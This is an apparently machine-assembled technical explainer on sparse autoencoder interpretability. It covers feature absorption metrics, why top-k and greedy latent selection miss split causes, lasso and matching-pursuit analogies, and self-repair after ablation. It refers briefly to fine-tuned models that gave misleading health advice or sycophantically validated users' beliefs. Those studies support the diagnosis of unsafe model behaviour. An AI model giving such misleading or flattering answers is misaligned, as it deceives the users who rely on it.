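1. Find the main latents for the letter with the k-sparse probe described earlier. If the letter is split, as L is, all the split latents count as main latents.
2. Collect the tokens on which every main latent is silent but the linear probe correctly recognises the letter. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
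3. On those tokens, estimate the ablation effect of every latent with integrated gradients, a form of attribution that adds up gradients along the path from a baseline to the actual activation instead of taking a single gradient.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

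$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of the letter's tokens that the linear probe recognises}}$$

The researchers chose both thresholds by looking at examples. The first is a quick filter, and they expect any value between 0 and 0.05 to give similar results, since most absorbing latents have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15. They consider any value from 0.5 to 3.0 reasonable for the second. On "short", latent 1085's lead is above 5, so any threshold in that range would give the same result.

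They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from the Gemma Scope collection and smaller numbers that they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, varied widely from letter to letter, and showed no clear pattern by layer. L0 also affects how well the best latent classifies first letters. At low L0, it rarely fires on the wrong tokens but misses many of the right ones, and at high L0 the reverse is true. No latent did as well on average as the linear probe.

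The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because, around layer 18, attention heads move information about the first letter from the word's position to the later position where the model answers. In later layers, ablating a latent at the word's position no longer changes the answer, whether or not that latent has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in these layers, but this method cannot confirm it.

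They also expect the measured rate to be too low even where the metric works. The metric counts a case only if the main latents do not fire at all, so the two rows of the toy table in which the parent latent fired at 0.22 and 0.12 would not count. It also requires a single dominant latent, which excludes cases where two or three specific latents share the parent's direction. The researchers accepted these omissions to be certain that the cases they counted were real.

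### Measuring absorption by projection

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran the eight tests in their benchmark, *SAEBench*, on more than 200 autoencoders. They wanted the absorption test to work at any layer. When they inspected cases by hand, they often saw partial absorption and absorption shared between several latents. In some autoencoders, most cases were of one or both of these kinds, which the original metric would have missed.

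So they dropped the ablation and calculate where the probe direction comes from in the reconstruction. Let $x$ be the activation and $q$ the unit direction of the probe. The main latents contribute $M$ along $q$, and the other latents contribute $A$:

$$M = \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot q), \qquad A = \sum_{i \in \text{other}} f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot q)$$

Only latents with a positive contribution enter the second sum. If the probe recognises the letter and $M$ is smaller than $x \cdot q$, so that the main latents do not account for all of the letter's direction, the token receives the score

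$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it receives zero. The absorption score of the autoencoder is the average over all tokens on which the probe is correct. On "short", where $M$ is zero, the score would be 1. In the second row of the toy table it would be about 0.78.

The definition also sets a minimum for how much the other latents contribute, a minimum for how similar they are to the probe, and a maximum for how many of them count. The settings published with the benchmark turn off all three limits, so any latent with a small positive component along $q$ adds to the score, even if it has nothing to do with spelling. Suppose $x \cdot q$ is 10, the main latents contribute 8, and 40 unrelated latents contribute 0.05 each through accidental overlap. The score is $2/(2+8) = 0.2$, although no latent has absorbed anything in the sense of the "short" case.

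Other researchers set the limits differently, so absorption scores are comparable only if their settings match. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity to the probe of at least 0.1, and requires them to supply at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe. It separately reports full absorption, which requires the main latents to be inactive and one latent to supply 40% by itself. *Feature Hedging* (2025) distinguishes the benchmark's absorption score from an "absorption fraction" that detects partial absorption.

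The two approaches agree on the main trends. Karvonen and colleagues also found that absorption decreases as L0 rises. It worsened in every design as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries together. One metric tends to undercount absorption and the other can overcount it, so their agreement is better evidence than either set of scores alone. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, however, the benchmark's tests of known concepts, including absorption, gave quite different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model this small represents concepts such as spelling less robustly.

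Nobody seems to have checked the absorption score as thoroughly as the benchmark's other measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of those other measures and concluded that researchers should drop two. He left absorption out because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

### Where the two metrics disagree

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Dvořák (2026), an independent researcher, tried both metrics on a variable other than spelling. Dvořák first reproduced first-letter absorption at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. The absorption rate averaged 3.2%, ranging from 1.0% at an L0 of 445 to 12.7% at an L0 of 22.

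Those percentages can matter even if they look small, because absorption removes a whole child category, such as every occurrence of "short", rather than random tokens. If the unsafe output belongs to that category, the parent latent may not activate on any of the cases that interest the investigator.

Dvořák then used each metric to measure how often a single latent dominates in place of the main ones for capitalisation. With the projection metric, the rate was 0.12 in a sample of 130, against 0.03 for a random direction, which suggests some absorption. With the ablation metric, the rate was zero across all 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B and all 273 in Gemma 2 9B, so it found no case in which the model relies on a substitute latent.

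He ruled out several uninteresting explanations:

- **The model cannot do the task.** Gemma 2 9B answers questions about capitalisation with 91% accuracy.
- **Ablation has no effect at that layer.** At the same layer and L0, the ablation metric gives a rate of 4.5% for spelling.
- **Spelling is simply easier for the model.** When he made the first-letter task harder, until accuracy fell to about 90%, the ablation metric still gave 1.7% to 3.5%.

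Dvořák concludes that the projection metric reports too much absorption when a variable is spread over several latents. Capitalisation is common and correlates with many other things, so a dictionary of this size may well spread it over several latents. He also noticed that the rate from the ablation metric rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's first-letter accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection metric stayed at around 0.60. The ablation rate therefore depends partly on how well the model performs the task, and a low rate may reflect a weak model as much as a good dictionary.

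This is a single result from one researcher, and the effect is small. The 95% confidence intervals for 0.12 and 0.03 overlap slightly (0.077 to 0.191 and 0.014 to 0.081). He also tested other properties, such as common suffixes, but had too few tokens to learn much from them, and all the dictionaries come from one family of models and one training method. His version of the projection metric requires one dominant latent, which SAEBench's published settings do not, so 0.12 is not the score the benchmark would give. Capitalisation may still be absorbed despite the zero, because the ablation metric cannot count absorption that several latents share. Still, the result suggests that investigators should not treat a projection score as proof that the model uses the absorbing latent.

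### A threshold for a different kind of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) offers a formula for when absorption should occur, but uses the word for almost the reverse effect. There, a dictionary absorbs a family of child variables when it replaces them with one latent for their shared parent, such as "fruit" for apple, banana and pear.

In their model, each child has the direction $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. The unit vector $v$ is the parent direction that all the children share, $r_i$ is a unit vector specific to one child, and $\alpha$ determines how much the children differ. All these vectors are orthogonal. When $k$ children are present at once, the activation is

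$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i$$

where $S$ is the set of children present. Each active latent costs $\lambda$, whatever its strength. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs $x$ exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with a single latent for $v$ pays $\lambda$ only once but loses everything specific to the children, which adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is the cheaper option when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k < \lambda k$, or

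$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.50 for two children and 0.33 for four, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of children grows. A single child has no threshold, because its latent incurs the same penalty as the parent's and leaves no error. In this model, a general latent for misleading advice would never be the better choice for an answer that is misleading in only one way.

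In the "short" case, the dictionary keeps the specific latent but the general one has gaps where it fails to fire, whereas in *HiPACE* the dictionary keeps the general latent and loses the specific ones. Zhang and colleagues note this difference and state that their theorem does not predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured. An investigator therefore cannot use the threshold to estimate how often a general latent fails to fire.

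The evidence for the formula is also weaker in real models than in the idealised one. On synthetic data, a direct comparison of the two costs matched the prediction in all 30 settings, which is expected because the formula is derived from those costs. Trained autoencoders came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. For a real model, the researchers used families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, to measure whether the dictionaries for Pythia-160M were closer to the parent direction or to the child directions. The results followed the predicted order at layers 6 and 11, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 on families held out for the final test.

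But this was their second measure. Their preregistered measure produced a correlation of +0.41, where they had required −0.6 or lower, and they traced the failure to differences in family size. When they steered the model, parent and child directions also shifted the output by the same amount, so the experiment could not separate the parent's effect from its children's.

### How far the evidence goes beyond spelling

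Nearly all the measurements of absorption in language models come from spelling. Spelling is a practical choice because both metrics need a probe trained on correct labels, and every word has a known first letter. The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* also points out this reliance on spelling as a limitation, and gives the hypothetical example of a latent for deceptive behaviour that leaves out deception on Mondays. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, but it relies on projection and does not ablate the absorbing latents.

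There are reasons to expect absorption in variables that matter for safety. The derivation requires only a parent feature, a child feature and a reward for sparsity, so it is not specific to letters. Misleading advice has many possible child features, and the toy models suggest that absorption can occur even when a child does not always imply its parent.

But spelling may also be unusually prone to absorption. A word always has the same first letter, so the hierarchy is perfect, and thousands of specific words could have latents that absorb the first-letter feature. Whether a sentence about ibuprofen is misleading depends on the rest of the answer and on the facts, and a latent for "ibuprofen" will fire on good advice as well as bad. That latent could not absorb the direction for misleading advice without adding it to good answers too. A latent for something narrower, such as a false denial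 of a drug interaction, could absorb the direction without this problem, if the dictionary contains one. The capitalisation result is another reason not to assume that absorption rates for spelling apply to other features.

A brief search of the literature found no direct demonstration of absorption for harm, deception or refusal, although one may exist. The nearest work, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), breaks down the direction for refusal into latents for hedging, official language, polite phrasing, apology and the opening word of a refusal. The researchers tested only the opening-word latent causally, and they did not measure absorption. Their autoencoder explained about half of the variance in the activations, and they warn that splitting and absorption could make the identities of its latents unreliable. Checking whether the apology latent, for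 instance, has gaps like the one at "short" would require labelled refusals, a probe for apology, and an ablation on the refusals where the probe detects an apology but the latent does not fire.

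## Why do top-k and greedy selection miss a split or absorbed cause?

Splitting and absorption change which latents represent a variable, but not what the variable does to the output. Top-k and greedy selection score latents rather than variables, so the same cause can rank first in one dictionary and far lower in another.

### The total does not depend on the split

Let $g$ be the gradient of an unsafe score, such as the difference in log-probabilities used earlier. Adding up the attributions of all the latents in the dictionary gives

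$$\sum_i f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i) = g \cdot \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i = g \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{dec})$$

The right-hand side contains only the gradient, the reconstructed vector and the decoder bias. If these are the same for two dictionaries, their attributions have the same total, however they divide the vector into latents. The gradient will be the same if the investigator adds the reconstruction error back, as Chanin and colleagues do, because the model then receives its original activation with either dictionary.

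The argument also works for part of a dictionary. If four latents together contribute the vector that one latent contributed in a smaller dictionary, their four attributions add up to the attribution of that one latent. Suppose the variable adds 4 to the unsafe score. A single latent for it scores 4, four latents with equal shares score 1 each, and forty score 0.1 each. Ablating the whole group has the same effect in all three cases, since it takes the same vector out of the activation. But top-k selection compares the individual shares, and these shrink as the group grows. (The shares need not be equal, and one latent can even score above the total if another in the group has a negative attribution.)

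The formula that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used at OpenAI is an exception because it leaves out the encoder. Four latents with the same direction would each get the full score of 4, but they would take up four places on the shortlist. The formula also gives a parent latent credit on tokens where absorption stops it from firing. That helps an investigator notice the variable, although ablating the inactive latent would have no effect.

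### A constructed example: four topics and a tone

Imagine a model whose unsafe score is $4v + 1.5u$, where $v$ is "misleading" and $u$ is "confident tone". Both equal 1 on every unsafe prompt. The dictionary has one latent for confident tone but no general latent for misleading advice. Instead, four latents each carry $v$ on one topic, and each topic makes up a quarter of the prompts. The attributions are:

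| Latent | Medical | Financial | Legal | Travel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading medical advice | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Misleading financial advice | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Misleading legal advice | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Misleading travel advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Confident tone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An investigator who ranks latents by their average and keeps only the top one will identify the confident tone as the cause. But removing $u$ lowers the score only from 5.5 to 4, while removing $v$ lowers it to 1.5. With $n$ equally common topics, each topic latent averages $4/n$, so tone ranks first once there are three or more topics.

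Greedy selection fails in the same way. The effects in this example are additive, so each latent improves the result by the same amount whatever else is in the set. Forward addition therefore picks latents in the same order as top-k selection.

Ranking the latents separately on each prompt reveals $v$. On a medical prompt, the medical latent scores 4 and tone scores 1.5, and the other topics follow the same pattern. A different latent therefore ranks first for each of the four topics, and the labels of these latents share the word "misleading". This works because each latent represents $v$ on only one topic. If all four fired on every prompt and contributed 1 each, tone would rank first on every prompt as well as on average.

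### A constructed example: three latents and a threshold

Suppose three latents always fire together and each adds 2 to a total. The model gives the unsafe output whenever the total is 3 or more.

| Latents removed | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Unsafe |
| Any one | 4 | Unsafe |
| Any two | 2 | Safe |
| All three | 0 | Safe |

A greedy search for latents to ablate stops at once, because ablating any one of the three leaves the output unchanged. An investigator who trusts this result will conclude that none of them matters. A greedy search that starts with all three at zero and restores them one at a time does no better, because restoring any one brings the total only to 2 and the output is still safe. Backward pruning ends with two of the three latents, and which two depends on the order of the tests.

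Attribution on the total gives each latent a score of 2 and so finds all three, but attribution on the probability of the unsafe output may miss them. Suppose this probability follows a sigmoid, $P = \sigma(2(s-3))$, where $s$ is the total. At $s = 6$ the probability is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, so each latent's attribution is only 0.01. Ablating one latent lowers the probability by 0.12, and ablating all three lowers it by 0.995. The three attributions add up to about 3% of the joint effect, and the three single ablations add up to about 35%. An investigator looking for redundant latents should therefore score them on a quantity that has not levelled off, such as a difference in logits.

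Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analysed this kind of failure for circuits, the sets of connected model components that carry out a task. They describe three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and each input to an ADDER gate adds something to the result. According to their analysis, a greedy search that removes connections recovers only part of an OR gate. Gradient estimates recover none of it, because removing one input changes nothing while another is present. Both methods recover ADDER gates completely. A small transformer built to contain the three gates behaved as they predicted.

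By contrast, restoring components one at a time to a damaged model identifies every input to an OR gate, since each is sufficient by itself, but misses inputs to an AND gate. Both kinds of one-at-a-time test fail on the three latents above because the output needs any two of them, so no single latent is necessary or sufficient.

### A constructed example: misleading advice about doses

For absorption, suppose the score is again $4v + 1.5u$, but the dictionary has a general latent for misleading advice. This parent latent carries $v$ on 90% of the unsafe prompts. On the other 10%, a narrower latent fires and carries $v$ instead. It responds to false statements about drug doses, and the investigator labels it "drug dose" because its top examples are all about doses.

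On average, the parent latent contributes 3.6 to the score, the confident tone latent 1.5 and the "drug dose" latent 0.4, so top-2 selection keeps the parent and tone latents. Ablating those two lowers the average score by 93%, from 5.5 to 0.4. The score falls to 0 on nine prompts out of ten but only to 4 on the tenth, so the average makes the explanation look more complete than it is.

If the investigator then studies the prompts that are still unsafe, the "drug dose" latent ranks first with a score of 4. $v$ acts on these prompts just as it does on the others, but the developer may conclude from the label that the model has a problem with doses and retrain it on dosage tables. Ranking prompt by prompt finds the right latent here, but the label doesn't show what the latent carries, as was also true of the latent for "short".

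Here the investigator would do better to rank latents by the share of prompts that each ablation makes safe, counting an output as unsafe when its score is 3 or more. The parent gets 90%, "drug dose" gets 10%, and tone gets 0%, because removing tone leaves every score at 4 or above. Top-2 selection then keeps both latents that carry $v$. But judging by the final output hid all three latents in the threshold example, and an investigator doesn't know in advance which situation applies.

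A greedy search that scores its choices by the final output also picks the parent and then "drug dose", unless an extra 10% falls below its stopping threshold. If the absorbing latent covered one unsafe prompt in a thousand, almost any stopping rule would leave it out.

### Choosing among correlated predictors

Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, in which they have to choose a few predictors from many that overlap. The standard tool is the lasso, a regression that penalises the total size of its weights:

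$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_\beta \|Y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$$

Each column of $X$ holds one predictor, which here would be one latent's activations over all the prompts, and the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Chanin and colleagues choose the latents for their k-sparse probe using a logistic regression with the same kind of penalty, so that step is itself a form of lasso.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso selects the right predictors. Let $C_{11}$ contain the overlaps among the relevant predictors, and $C_{21}$ the overlaps between irrelevant and relevant ones. Their irrepresentable condition requires, for every irrelevant predictor,

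$$\big|C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)})\big| < 1$$

where $\beta_{(1)}$ holds the true weights of the relevant predictors. In words, take an irrelevant predictor, express it as well as possible in terms of the relevant ones, and add up the coefficients with the signs of the true weights. If the sum exceeds 1 in size, the lasso cannot reliably pick out the true set, however much data it has and however strong the penalty is.

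Splitting alone can break this condition. Suppose that the unsafe score is $4v$, so tone has no effect, but tone is present on 81% of the unsafe prompts, evenly across the four topics, and on no safe ones. Scale all latents to the same mean square and measure overlap by their average product. If one latent carries $v$, its overlap with tone is 0.9, which is below 1, so the condition holds. If four topic latents carry $v$, each has an overlap of 0.45 with tone. The topics never occur together, so the overlaps add up to $4 \times 0.45 = 1.8$, and the condition fails. The lasso tends to put weight on tone because a single weight there can reproduce most of the effect of four weights on topics.

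Forward addition also has a close relative in this literature. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the predictor that best matches what is still unexplained, refits all the weights chosen so far, and repeats. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that it finds the correct set if

$$\max_\psi \|\Phi_{opt}^{+}\,\psi\|_1 < 1$$

$\psi$ runs over the predictors outside the correct set, and $\Phi_{opt}^{+}\,\psi$ holds the coefficients that best express $\psi$ in terms of the correct ones. In the tone example, the sum is again 0.9 without the split and 1.8 with it. Without the split, the single latent for $v$ matches the score with a strength of 4, against 3.6 for tone, so the search correctly picks the latent for $v$ first. After the split, each topic latent matches with a strength of 2, so the search picks the tone latent first, although it has no effect. The search therefore needs five steps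 to collect the four topic latents.

Tropp also gives a condition that is easier to check. If no two predictors overlap by more than $\mu$, the method recovers every correct set of $m$ predictors as long as

$$m < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^{-1} + 1\right)$$

With an overlap of 0.7, the limit is 1.2, so the guarantee covers only causes that consist of a single latent. This bound assumes the worst case, and orthogonal matching pursuit often succeeds beyond it. But *Sparse recovery conditions for Orthogonal Least Squares* (Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues, 2011) showed that in some dictionaries, the method never recovers certain subsets that fail Tropp's exact condition.

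Zou and Hastie (2003), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Elastic Net, with Applications to Microarrays*, had a different complaint about the lasso. Genes that belong to the same biological pathway often have highly correlated activity, and a researcher would like to select all of them or none. The lasso tends to keep one gene from the group, more or less arbitrarily. Their elastic net adds a penalty on the squared weights, $\lambda_2\|\beta\|_2^2$, which produces what they call a grouping effect. For two weights with the same sign, they prove that

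$$\frac{\big|\hat\beta_i - \hat\beta_j\big|}{\|Y\|} \le \frac{1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two predictors. (The bound applies before a final rescaling of the weights.) As $\rho$ approaches 1, the two weights become equal.

This would help with the three latents in the threshold example, which always fire together and so have a correlation of 1. It would do little for the other two examples, because the grouping effect applies to predictors that rise and fall together, and latents that divide a variable by topic or through absorption fire on different prompts. Exactly one of the four topic latents fires on each unsafe prompt, so any two of them have a correlation of −1/3 across those prompts. Exactly one of the parent and "drug dose" latents fires on each unsafe prompt, so their correlation is −1.

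The analogy has other limits. The theorems assume that a correct set of predictors exists and is on the list, but the four topic latents are "correct" only relative to one dictionary, and another might have three or forty. Regression also uses only observations, whereas an investigator can intervene on the model. In the case where tone had no effect, attribution and ablation would both have given it a score of zero, however closely it accompanied misleading advice. Causal scores like these avoid mistaking a correlate for a cause, but they can still be diluted. The theorems also assume that the response is linear and stays the same when predictors are added or removed, which is not always true of language models.

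### Self-repair

When researchers ablate part of a language model, other parts often compensate, so the output changes by less than the ablated part directly contributed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the model's leading answer, also reduced it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly added 10 to the answer's logit might therefore lower that logit by only 3. McGrath and colleagues warn that ranking components by ablation effect misrepresents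 how the intact network works.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

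Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which divides the final activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. An investigator can therefore see compensation even when no other component has changed what it does.

Compensation affects selection as well as measurement, because the parts that compensate may look unimportant beforehand. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisits a well-studied task in which GPT-2 Small must work out which of two people receives a drink. Three attention heads supply the name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum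 of the separate removals. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. No score built from those measurements can distinguish the two, so a larger k can include such backups only by including irrelevant components too.

The newest account disputes the idea that backups lie dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal outright, the researchers changed it in steps and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict. Its contribution followed a straight line,

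$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when its signal is reversed. A backup that switched on only after the loss would produce a bend instead. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of these the slope was negative, which means that the component contributes more as the core weakens. One such neuron in Gemma 2 9B opposed the verdict by 2.1 in the intact model and supported it by 3.9 once the core's signal was sufficiently disturbed.

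On this account, much of the apparent repair is existing opposition to the core that weakens when the core does. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and one answer position, so the straight-line relationship may not hold for longer answers. The dispute changes little for an investigator who shortlists the highest-scoring components, because the list leaves out both dormant backups, which score about zero in the intact model, and opposing components, which score below zero.

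Self-repair does not always occur, however. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found in each of four models and searched again for a replacement. It found almost nothing, although the paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

Most of this evidence concerns attention heads, neurons and whole layers rather than latents. Ablating one latent doesn't change the other latents of the same autoencoder at that token, because the encoder has already computed them all from the original activation. An absorbing latent therefore cannot compensate for an ablated parent latent. Any compensation has to come from later computation, and may show up in the latents of other autoencoders.

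Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested TopK autoencoders trained on two sizes of the small Pythia model. These autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents at each token. In 74% to 89% of cases, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's autoencoder kept. A small increase in score can lift a latent from just below the cutoff to above it, and its activation then jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value. First-order attribution keeps the original selection, so it misses every latent that newly passes the cutoff. On one pair of autoencoders, its median error was 74% of the size of the true change in activations. Li reduced this error to 12% by predicting every latent's new score and applying the selection rule again.

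Some of this turnover doesn't reflect a change in what the model computes. When Li used both predictions to estimate the model's preference for the correct verb form, the one with the updated selection was less accurate. The latents that entered and left the selection made the change in the model look larger than it was. In a ReLU autoencoder, which has no such cutoff, latents that switched on or off accounted for only about 5% of the change in activations. So when a new latent appears after an ablation, the investigator has to test whether it affects the output.

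Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that some of the latents relevant to a model's refusal of harmful requests were inactive until the researchers removed other latents. In the intact model, such a latent has zero activation and zero attribution, just like the thousands of latents unrelated to refusal.

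## Which selection scores find the latents that matter?

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared attribution with activity on two misaligned models at OpenAI. For the first, which was fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, they had shortlisted 100 latents by the difference in attribution across 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They also shortlisted 100 by activity, choosing the latents whose activation differed most between this model and a separate, aligned model. Then they steered with every latent on both lists, subtracting its direction in the misaligned model or adding it in the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

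The attribution list contained more latents that could raise or lower misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same in the second case, where the model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers collected 148 pairs of answers for that case.

Attribution therefore produced the better shortlist both times, but the two lists differ in more than the score. One compares two answers from the same model, and the other compares two models. Fine-tuning can change many latents that have nothing to do with the misbehaviour, so part of the advantage may come from comparing answers instead of models. Activity could not have ranked latents on the first comparison at all. The researchers computed attribution on the tokens of the prompt, which both answers share, so the activation $a_t$ is the same for both and only the gradients differ:

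$$\delta^{bad}_{i,t} - \delta^{good}_{i,t} = -\big((g^{bad}_t - g^{good}_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

A difference in activity over those tokens would be zero for every latent.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. It fires most strongly on long political arguments and promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The researchers call it the "provocative" latent, and steering with it makes the model aggressive and often violent in tone. It is a strong candidate for a shared cause of the two behaviours, but the ranking is an average over many prompts and may not hold for a particular answer. For example, a calm, confident statement that ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner is not provocative, so an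 investigator would have to check whether this latent contributed to it.

### What happens when the formula leaves out the encoder

The OpenAI formula can give a high score to a latent that did not fire, as the toy example of absorption shows. In that example, the activation is $p + c$. The parent latent has direction $p$ but does not fire, while the absorbing latent has direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires at $\sqrt{2}$. Suppose that the unsafe score rises by 1 for each unit along $p$ and does not depend on $c$, and that the average activation is zero.

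| Latent | Activation | Attribution with the encoder | Projection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbing latent | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

The projection scores add up to 2, although $p$ contributes only 1 to the unsafe score. An alarm on the parent latent would not go off, even though the parent scores as high as the absorbing latent.

Steering cannot reveal this problem, because an inactive latent with the right direction also passes that test. The OpenAI results are therefore evidence about decoder directions, but they don't establish that each latent on the list was active when the model gave the misaligned answer.

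The formula also counts a shared direction more than once when the latents' directions are similar but not identical. If two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of $r$, and the part of the second direction that differs from the first is unrelated to both the gradient and the activation, then each of the formula's two factors shrinks by $r$ and the second latent gets $r^2$ times the score of the first. At a similarity of 0.9 it gets 81% of the score, and at 0.7 it gets 49%, even if it never fires. Steering would not filter out these near-duplicates, because they all push the model in much the same way. The top latents in the first case promote words such as "outrage", "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral". These latents could be separate causes or partly the same direction, and the researchers do not report how similar the directions are.

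### Why observation does not determine the effect of an intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, conclude that in general no score computed from a model's observed activations and outputs can predict what an intervention will do. Such observational scores include correlations, differences in average activation and probe weights.

A case with two prompts shows why. Let the activations be $x_1$ and $x_2$, let $F(x)$ be the output, and choose a unit vector $v$ at right angles to $x_1 - x_2$. Now consider another possible output function,

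$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v\cdot(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so $F$ and $F_t$ agree on everything the investigator has observed, and every observational score is the same for both. But steering by $\varepsilon v$ changes $F_t$ by $\varepsilon t$ more than it changes $F$. Since $t$ can be any number, the observations are compatible with a steering effect of any size, positive or negative.

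More prompts leave fewer such directions, but a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts grouped by answer and length. No group in their evaluation data had more than 11 prompts, so the differences between a group's activations covered at most ten dimensions. In the median case, over 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside those dimensions.

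The argument assumes that the investigator knows almost nothing else about the output function. Anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient, which distinguishes $F$ from $F_t$. A large, varied sample of text would also cover many more directions than 11 similar prompts, so the problem is probably most serious for someone studying a rare unsafe answer with only a few examples.

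### Three sources of error

Guo and colleagues then work out how far a probe's prediction can be from the effect of a small intervention. Their probe is a linear regression of the output on how far the activation at the last token of the prompt extends along a latent's decoder direction. Multiplying its slope by the average change that the intervention makes along that direction gives the predicted effect, $\rho$. The attribution, $\alpha$, multiplies the change on each prompt by the gradient on that prompt and averages the results. They prove that the gap always splits exactly into three terms:

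$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The first term, $s$, called the Stein residual, arises when the output is a curved function of the activation, so that a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the average local gradient. The omitted-variable term, $c$, comes from everything that varies with the latent across prompts but does not change when the investigator intervenes on the latent alone. The last term, $e$, is the covariance between the size of the change to the latent and the gradient. It matters for ablation, which removes more where a latent fires more strongly, and is zero for steering by a fixed vector.

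They give a small example of each. The actual change in the table comes from putting the new values into the output function.

| Activation | Output | Intervention | Probe | Attribution | Actual change | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 | $s$ |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $c$ |
| $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | $e$ |

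The second row resembles a case where two latents represent the same variable but later layers use only one of them. A probe on the unused latent predicts an effect because the other always varies with it. Guo and colleagues mention that splitting and absorption can cause this, since both can leave a dictionary with latents whose activity depends on one another.

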